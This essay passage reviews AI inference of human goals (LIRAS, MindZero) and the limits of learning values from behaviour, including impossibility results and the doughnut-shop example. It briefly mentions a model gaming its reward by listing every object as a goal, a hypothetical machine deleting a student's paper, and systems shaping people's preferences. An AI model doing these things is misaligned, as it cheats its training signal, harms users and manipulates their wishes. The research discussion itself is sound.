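### LIRAS: a language model writes the agent model

A planner has a practical disadvantage, which is that someone has to describe each new world to it. In LIRAS (Language-Informed Rational Agent Synthesis), Ying and colleagues leave this work to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small vision-language model. It works in four steps:

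1. Gemini reads the instructions and writes a model of the world in a planning language. The model lists the kinds of object, their properties, and what each action requires and changes. If the code is invalid, Gemini tries again.
2. Gemini writes a model of the agent, which specifies what is unknown about it. In a maze this might be the goal, and in the food-truck task it also includes what the student believes about trucks that are out of sight. All possibilities start out equally likely.
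3. Gemini converts each frame into symbols, one grid cell at a time. The program then works out which action would turn each scene into the next.
4. A separate program does inverse planning over the possible goals, beliefs, rewards and costs.

The assumption of rationality is still built in, because the program in the fourth step always models agents as tending to choose actions with higher expected utility. Gemini only specifies what the agent might want or know and how its world works.

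LIRAS, the inverse-planning system compared with o3 earlier, gives ratings that correlate with people's at an average of 0.79 on the astronaut and food-truck tasks and 0.76 on the mazes. The averages for o3 are 0.53 and 0.72. When Gemini draws the conclusions from LIRAS's symbols, the averages fall to 0.09 and 0.37. On the mazes, the ratings from two halves of the participants correlate at 0.77.

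Unlike AGENT's comparison, the comparison with Gemini changes only the inference step, so the inverse-planning program must account for most of the improvement. The result applies to a small model, and a stronger one might do better with the same symbols. On the mazes, o3's answers were already nearly as close to people's as LIRAS's were.

LIRAS also adjusted better when the rules changed. In the reusable-key maze that o3 got wrong, LIRAS rated the two gems about equally likely, as people did.

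So far the method works only in grid worlds. The instructions must state the size of the grid and every action the agent can take, whereas people can often guess such rules. Ying and colleagues also found errors in the code and symbols and reduced them with repeated checks. They acknowledge that LIRAS can't yet handle the complexities of interactions between several agents, especially competing ones.

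### MindZero: the planner as a teacher

LIRAS runs its planner every time it makes a judgment, which can be slow. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a planner only during training. They want to train a model to watch someone work, guess the person's goal and start helping, without using labeled examples of what people had in mind.

During training, the model sees what an agent has done so far and proposes several goals, m₁ to m_N, with probabilities q₁ to q_N. An evaluator then estimates how likely the observed actions would be if each goal were correct. The model's reward is:

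R = Σ qᵢ log[P(actions | mᵢ) × P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

The first sum is higher when the model gives more probability to goals that explain the actions well and were plausible to begin with. The second part rewards the model for spreading its probability over several goals. Reinforcement learning then makes answers with higher rewards more likely.

Suppose the model proposes two goals that were equally plausible beforehand, and the actions have a probability of 0.08 under one and 0.02 under the other. Leaving out the equal priors, the reward is −2.30 if the model gives the goals probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. It falls to −2.53 if the model is certain of the better goal or gives each goal a probability of 0.5. Bayes' rule gives 0.8 and 0.2, so the reward is highest when the model makes the same inference as an inverse planner. After training, it makes this inference in one step, without the planner.

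In the grid-world experiments, the evaluator is a planner, so the assumption of rationality enters through the reward. In the household experiments, the evaluator is a large language model, Qwen3-235B, which estimates how likely the actions are, so the assumption comes from whatever that model learned in training. MindZero therefore needs no labels, but it still relies on a prior idea of how goals lead to actions.

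Zhang and colleagues tested the models on questions with two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The grid questions are about which colored blocks someone wants to put together, and the household questions are about what a person searching an apartment wants or believes. AutoToM is an earlier method that combines a language model with explicit Bayesian inference each time it answers.

| | Grid questions | Household questions |
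|---|---|---|
| Small model before MindZero training | 37.7% | 34.8% |
| The same model after training | 95.0% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning | 50.7% | 73.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.7% | 60.8% |
| Best AutoToM result | 57.3% | 80.2% |

The small model is Qwen3-VL-4B in the first column and Llama-3.2-3B in the second. MindZero did best on the grid questions and used about a hundredth as much computation as AutoToM with the same small model. AutoToM did slightly better on the household questions, but with the much larger Gemini 3 Flash. These results don't include people's accuracy.

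The grid world is a favorable test for MindZero. The "human" in it is a program that takes short paths to its goal, with some random moves, which is close to what the planner assumes. Unlike Shu and colleagues with AGENT, Zhang and colleagues didn't leave whole types of problem out of training, so a score of 95% doesn't show that the model would handle a new kind of obstacle.

In a second set of tests, the model had to keep updating its guess while a helper acted on it. Speedup is the time the person needs alone divided by the time with help, minus one. In the grid world, MindZero's speedup was 23% to 24.5%, while every other model's was close to zero. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash changed their guesses so often that the helper never picked anything up. But MindZero's instructions, unlike those for the untrained models, included the rule that the person always fetches the nearer block first,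 so part of its advantage may come from that hint.

In simulated apartments, a trained Qwen3-4B produced a speedup of 19.1%, compared with 2.3% before training and 17.7% for Gemini 3 Flash. Removing the reward term that encourages several guesses reduced the speedup to 5.2%. Removing the reward's check on whether a goal is plausible reduced it only to 17.0%, but that check also prevents the model from cheating by listing every object in the apartment as part of the goal, which makes almost any action seem to fit. The paper's main text says the training and test apartments were different, but its appendix lists one apartment in both.

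Zhang and colleagues then had 12 students do four household tasks in the simulator. The students worked 19.7% faster with MindZero's help (standard error 6.3%), 23.4% faster with Gemini 3 Flash (standard error 6.4%), and 2.6% faster with the untrained model, which slowed them down on two of the tasks. The difference between MindZero and Gemini was not statistically significant (p = .24), though 12 people are too few to show that the two are equally helpful. A small model can therefore learn to infer goals from a planner or a larger model's judgments, but Gemini helped these students at least about as much without this training.

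## Should a machine learning human values copy human attributions?

A machine that learns human values should be able to predict which goals people attribute to one another, but it shouldn't assume those attributions are always correct. No machine can infer values from behavior without some assumption about how people choose, and the assumptions people share are a reasonable place to start. But they can be wrong, and observing more behavior doesn't always reveal the error.

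### Predicting observers and finding out what people want

Predicting what an observer would say an agent wants is a different task from finding out what the agent wants. If the observer is mistaken, a machine that reproduces the observer's answer has still succeeded at prediction, but it would be acting on the mistake if it used that answer to help the agent.

BIB and AGENT test only whether a model can predict observers' reactions. In AGENT, a program gave each agent a random preference and moved it along routes the designers had written by hand. The agent pursues its object efficiently in the expected video, so an expectation of efficiency is correct by construction. In a surprising video the agent may go to the other object, but only because the program sent it there, so there is no fact about whether it changed its mind or made a mistake. BIB's designers also chose what each agent would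 pursue. A high score therefore can't show that a model would correctly interpret real people, who don't always act efficiently. Replacing the answer key with babies' looking times wouldn't change this.

The same distinction arises in inverse reinforcement learning, a close relative of inverse planning that looks for a reward function that would explain someone's behavior. A reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that a robot built to imitate an expert needs only a reward function that produces the right behavior, whereas learning the expert's preferences requires the right reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the method's success at predicting trajectories for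 self-driving vehicles, but calls finding the reward function an ill-posed problem because many reward functions would produce the same behavior.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes they could quit. A model could correctly predict every time this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

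### Why behavior alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior is compatible with any values at all if the observer assumes nothing about how rational the person is. Their proof gives the observer every advantage. The observer already knows the person's policy π, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, so there is nothing left to learn by watching. The observer only has to divide the policy into a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns the person's wants into actions:

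p(R) = π

For any R, some planner makes this equation true. One such planner ignores what the person wants and always outputs π. Woodward's reaching experiment illustrates the problem. The table gives four explanations for a hand that always grasps the ball and leaves the bear.

| What the agent wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| The ball | It does what it wants most |
| To avoid the ball | It does what it wants least |
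| Nothing | It follows a fixed rule |
| To make exactly the movements it makes | It does what it wants most at each moment |

All four predict the same behavior in every situation, including after the toys trade places. Most people would consider only the first.

Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help. They measure complexity, K, as the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Running any explanation that fits will produce the person's policy, so a program for the policy needs to be at most slightly longer than a program for the explanation. A few more lines then turn the program for the policy into the fixed-rule explanation. With *a* and *b* as small constants:

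K(fixed rule, no wants) ≤ K(π) + a ≤ K(any explanation that fits) + a + b

The fixed rule is therefore always close to the simplest explanation available, and so is the last explanation in the table. Reversing an explanation also adds almost nothing to its length, because it takes only two changes of sign. A person who wants the exact opposite of R, −R, and always pursues it as badly as possible will behave identically to a person who pursues R well.

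The proof depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express simple operations, such as changing a sign, in a few lines. They also argue that the correct explanation is much longer than the fixed rule, because it has to describe a person's biases in detail. For example, it must specify why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. This claim about length is a conjecture, but the problem of reversed wants doesn't depend on it.

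It would be disastrous for a machine to act on a reversed reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about regret, the difference between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. If every reward function remains possible, whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible regret.

Evidence other than behavior can help. In one of their examples, a poker player with a strong hand calls instead of folding against an opponent who has been playing confidently. She may want to win money and have worked out that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that his cards are better. The two explanations give her exactly opposite rewards for this hand. An observer couldn't tell from her decision which explanation is right, but could tell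 from the reasoning that led to it, if the observer understood what each step meant.

### Reasons to start from human assumptions

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions that observation and a preference for simple explanations can't supply. They call these assumptions normative because they include a view of what counts as acting reasonably.

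The expectations in the infant experiments are good candidates. An observer who expects agents to act efficiently will reject the idea that the hand wants to avoid the ball, and one who also expects goals to be objects will reject the idea that the hand's goal is its own movements. Neither expectation follows from the hand's behavior, but a machine needs something like them to begin learning what people want.

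Another argument for copying people is more philosophical. Armstrong and Mindermann call an explanation of someone's behavior reasonable if it is compatible with human judgments about rationality, and they offer no independent test. If no such test exists, a machine that ignored human judgments entirely would be learning something other than what people mean by "wanting". This is a good reason to give weight to what people would conclude after careful thought and with full information, but a much weaker reason to give weight to their first impression of a moving shape.

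Shu and colleagues give two practical reasons for including human inductive biases in *AGENT*. First, the biases are a useful starting point because they probably help a machine find a better reward function from fewer examples. Second, a machine that found a good reward function another way would still have to anticipate how the people around it interpret actions.

A machine that needs to anticipate people has a strong reason to model their attributions, but not to believe them. Suppose a household robot detours around a wet floor that its owner can't see. The owner may think it is going to the wrong room. The robot needs to predict this misunderstanding so it can explain itself, but it should keep the prediction separate from its knowledge of where it is going. It can do the same when the owner misunderstands another person.

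The argument about learning from fewer examples holds only where the bias is correct. If a bias lets a machine reach a conclusion from eight trials, the machine will be wrong just as quickly about a person the bias doesn't fit.

People's judgments also vary, so a designer would have to decide whose to copy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which choice was rational in a puzzle about risk, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can affect how people describe their values. Infants' expectations may be part of a core that varies less, but that core covers only simple cases.

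### The doughnut shop

Expecting people to act efficiently is most misleading when they repeatedly make the same kind of mistake. Evans and colleagues give the example of Alice, who is choosing where to eat in a neighborhood with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. She sets out on the shortest route to the café, which passes the farther doughnut branch, and goes into that branch when she reaches it.

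The walk makes no sense for a perfect planner. If Alice had wanted the café, she would have kept walking. If she had wanted a doughnut, she would have gone to the nearer branch. But it does make sense for someone who plans to eat well and then gives in to temptation. Evans and colleagues model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a delay reduces the value of a reward:

value now = full value / (1 + k × delay)

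Suppose the café is worth 16 to Alice, a doughnut is worth 10, and k is 1. The two doughnut branches are seven and eight steps away, and the café is eleven.

| | Nearer branch | Farther branch | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/8 = 1.25 | 10/9 = 1.11 | 16/12 = 1.33 |
| One step from the farther branch | – | 10/2 = 5 | 16/5 = 3.2 |

Alice starts out for the café because it has the highest value, but by the time she is beside the doughnut shop, the shop has a higher value than the café. This reversal couldn't happen if every step of delay reduced value by the same percentage. Economists would call Alice naive because she doesn't foresee the reversal. A sophisticated person with the same preferences would foresee it and take a longer route that avoided the shop.

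A single walk can be explained in several ways, so Evans and colleagues also gave their model three episodes involving one agent. The agent ate at the doughnut shop in two of them and took the long way around to the café in the other. A model that assumes rational choice with random errors infers that the agent prefers doughnuts, and has to treat the trip to the café as a mistake. The model that allows for temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, because the detour looks like an attempt to avoid the doughnut shop.

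When 50 people saw the same three episodes, 54% inferred that the agent preferred the café. Evans and colleagues call this a majority and give a 95% margin of error of 7 points. But 7 points is the standard error for a sample of 50. The 95% margin is about 14 points, so the result is consistent with an even split.

The study is therefore evidence against copying an efficiency expectation, but not against copying adults, many of whom already allow for temptation. In another experiment, 120 people saw an agent choose the café twice and then rated explanations for either Alice's walk or the detour. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the walk and avoiding temptation highest for the detour. Other people, who saw these episodes without that history, more often suggested that the agent was wrong about which shops were open or simply preferred one branch. These answers are sensible, but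 people split over the three episodes, so copying people wouldn't settle what this agent wants. Evans and colleagues call for alternatives to human judgments as the standard for such algorithms.

Their model also contains a value judgment. It defines Alice's preference as the value she gives each meal before any discount for delay, so her wish for a doughnut counts as a temptation rather than part of what she wants. Most people who are trying to eat well would agree. Someone who thinks Alice worries too much about her diet might not, and we can't tell from her walk who is right.

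### Assuming the wrong kind of mistake

A designer could add temptation and other known biases to a model, but choosing the wrong bias can also be harmful. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student probably underestimated the work, as people often do. A machine that explained everything by a weakness for immediate rewards might instead infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and might then delete the paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

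In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan compared the harm done by irrational behavior with the harm done by misunderstanding it. In simulations, an observer that knew which kind of irrationality a person had could usually infer the person's rewards fairly well. An observer that always assumed random errors did much worse, and this loss was much larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality. For example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead may walk to a small reward without noticing a large one farther away. An observer that assumes the person saw both will conclude that the large reward can't be worth much more.

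No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters how much harm a small error does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that in tasks with continuous actions, an observer can infer a badly wrong reward function even when the person's true behavior differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount. However, the proof places the differences at exactly the actions the observer happened to see, which is unlikely in practice.

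Their encouraging result requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never cause them to switch to vanilla. Under this condition:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

The constant c measures how strongly the condition holds. When it holds, a better model of the person lowers the upper bound on the error. The condition seems natural, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates it.

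They also tested the idea with ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed skilled play could have misjudged where they were trying to land. The inferred landing site became more accurate as the researchers made the assumed player more like the real ones. But they did this by blending in a model trained on the same players' games, so each change was an improvement by design. Psychologists who revise a theory of human choice can't be sure that the new version is more accurate.

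Skalse and Abate reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all possible ways of behaving identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. They proved that if an observer is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future or how actions affect the world, the distance between the inferred reward function and the person's actual one is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

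For example, suppose a reward function gives someone 990 points for entering a room and takes away 1,000 points for leaving it one step later. If each step of delay multiplies value by 0.99, the loss is worth 990 points on entry and cancels the gain. The person behaves as if the room had no effect, so an observer who assumes 0.99 can't rule this reward function out. If the true figure is 0.98, the loss is worth only 980 points on entry, and each visit seems to be worth 10. If both amounts were a thousand times larger, each visit would seem to be worth 10,000.

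An error in β is comparatively harmless because it changes the apparent size of a person's rewards but not how the person ranks different ways of behaving.

The two papers are compatible because they make different assumptions. Skalse and Abate ask what an observer can guarantee when almost any reward function is possible. Hong and colleagues assume that one reward function fits the behavior best, and their experiments had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing site. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues' distance measure can mislead, because two reward functions with values near zero can be numerically close but rank everything in opposite orders.

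Small errors about how people choose therefore do less damage when the observer already has a good idea of what people might want. Few people would consider a reward function that rewards someone for entering a room and penalizes them for leaving, so human assumptions about plausible goals could make inference safer even if human assumptions about rationality are slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions might help, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true one.

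### Learning people's mistakes from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn how people plan instead of relying on a designer's assumption about it. They simulated people moving around grids with rewards in seven places. Some planned perfectly, while others gave in to temptation, looked only a short way ahead, or misjudged risks. Each type had a noisy version that didn't always choose its best action. A neural network learned to imitate how the simulated people planned, and the researchers used the network to infer what those people wanted.

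The network needed a further assumption to avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified. In one method, the researchers gave it the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks. In another, they gave it none, but it started as a nearly perfect planner and then adjusted to the person. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards. The averages are calculated from the published results.

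| Method | People without noise | People with noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural planner, assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Neural planner, assumes random errors | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Neural planner, learns from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Neural planner, learns after starting near perfect | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Neural planner, learns without that start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
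| Exact planner, one fixed model for everyone | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning how people plan worked better on average than assuming either perfect planning or random errors. Shah and colleagues still conclude that the inaccuracy of neural planners outweighs this benefit, because an exact planner did better when its assumption fitted. The exact planner did do better on simulated people without noise, but it did much worse on noisy ones, and both successful learning methods beat it over all the simulated people. Their pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on already knowing which model fits a person. The result also dates from 2019, and a better neural planner would help the learning methods.

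Without the assumption that people plan fairly well, the network's inferred rewards were worth only 3% of the maximum, yet it predicted people's actions better than any other method. For perfect planners in new grids, it predicted 72% of actions, compared with 64% for the network that started near perfect. The exact planner predicted only 26%, partly because several actions are often equally good, but its inferred rewards were worth 98% of the maximum. A method can therefore predict behavior accurately and still be very wrong about what people want, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies.

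The simulated people always planned in the same way across similar tasks, and the method depended on this. Real people may have different planning habits at work, in a shop and at a poker table.

### What the observer doesn't know

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 describe cases in which behavior looks irrational because the observer's model leaves something out. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) considers medical records, which may omit things that a doctor could see at the time. A good decision can then look poor, and a machine may infer the wrong priorities. The paper's method looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's actions appear optimal. This gives experts something specific to check, but it doesn't prove what the doctor saw.

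Attention causes a similar problem. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a simulated driver who can't attend to everything on the road. The researchers gave an ordinary reward-inference method the driver's true reward function, and let it add other rewards and adjust its assumptions about how noisy the driver's choices were and how patient the driver was. No combination captured the driver's behavior. This mistake can be detected because the model fits badly. Misreading the two doughnut meals in Evans and colleagues' three episodes is more dangerous, because a model that assumes rational choice easily explains them as a preference for doughnuts.

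People also change as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still finding out what works. According to the paper, earlier methods that allowed for mistakes still assumed that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. A beginner's early choices may be weak evidence of what they will want once they know the options.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the argument from wants to beliefs. An agent's behavior only partly reveals its beliefs about how the world works, so an observer may not be able to predict what it will do when circumstances change. Luo and Baillargeon's babies seem to have allowed for a simple case of this, since they drew no conclusion about preference when an agent couldn't see the other toy.

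### Using attributions without relying on them alone

A machine can treat people's attributions as evidence about what someone wants and combine them with other evidence. Skalse and Abate recommend combining inverse reinforcement learning with other sources of data. People who know Alice would provide especially useful attributions, because they may know that she has been trying to avoid doughnuts. But the opinions of many strangers may be little more informative than the opinion of one, since strangers who all assume that she acts rationally will make the same mistake.

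A machine can also remain uncertain about how rational a person is. The BIB model by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues does this by being uncertain about β, and Evans and colleagues' model considers several kinds of agent at once. This is better than assuming perfect rationality, but it protects the machine only against the kinds of mistake its model includes. Uncertainty about β accounts for people who are careless, but not for people who regularly give in to temptation. More data also can't help the machine choose between explanations that predict exactly the same behavior.

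Asking the person is often the most direct solution. Alice could say whether she had gone out for a doughnut, hadn't known about the nearer branch, or had given in to temptation, all of which fit her walk. Her answer might also help with questions that her choices leave open, such as whether she does something that looks hard because she wants the result badly or because she finds the effort easy. But a machine still needs some assumption about how people's answers relate to what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people are partly blind to their own biases and that what they say about themselves can change with the wording or order of questions. A person's answer deserves considerable weight, particularly about plans and beliefs, but it isn't infallible.

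Tan Zhi-Xuan, who led the work on the BIB model, is also the lead author of *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposes a different target and a better assumption about mistakes, called resource rationality, which is the idea that many apparent mistakes come from a sensible use of limited time and thought. For example, people act from habit because planning every action would take too long. A machine that assumed resource rationality would give more weight to choices people had thought about for longer.

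Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that resource rationality may avoid the impossibility result. It gives a machine a reason to reject reversed wants, because a lack of time wouldn't make someone reliably choose the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought the approach would be extremely difficult in practice. They objected that explaining biases as well suited to an ancestral environment would assume that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's. Resource rationality also doesn't settle whether Alice's doughnut was a lapse or something she wanted.

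The change of target is more radical. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons when they have to choose, so preferences aren't basic facts about a person. Some choices have no settled answer. Someone deciding whether to leave a poor democracy for a rich country without political freedom may neither prefer one option nor find them equally good. A machine that looked for one reward function would report a preference the person doesn't have.

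They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their roles, such as the standards of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. An assistant would use what it learned about a person's preferences without having to maximize them. It would still need to attribute goals because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the goals of the person being helped. The standards would govern what the assistant does with its estimate, including when it should ask, give advice or leave Alice alone.

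Role-based standards are most useful where a machine can change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly through interaction with AI systems, so a system judged only by whether it satisfies expressed preferences can succeed by shaping them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a simple version in which a manipulative advertisement persuades people to buy a product and a machine concludes from the sales that they really like it. An observer who hadn't seen the advertisement would probably draw the same conclusion, because the buyers keep choosing the same object.
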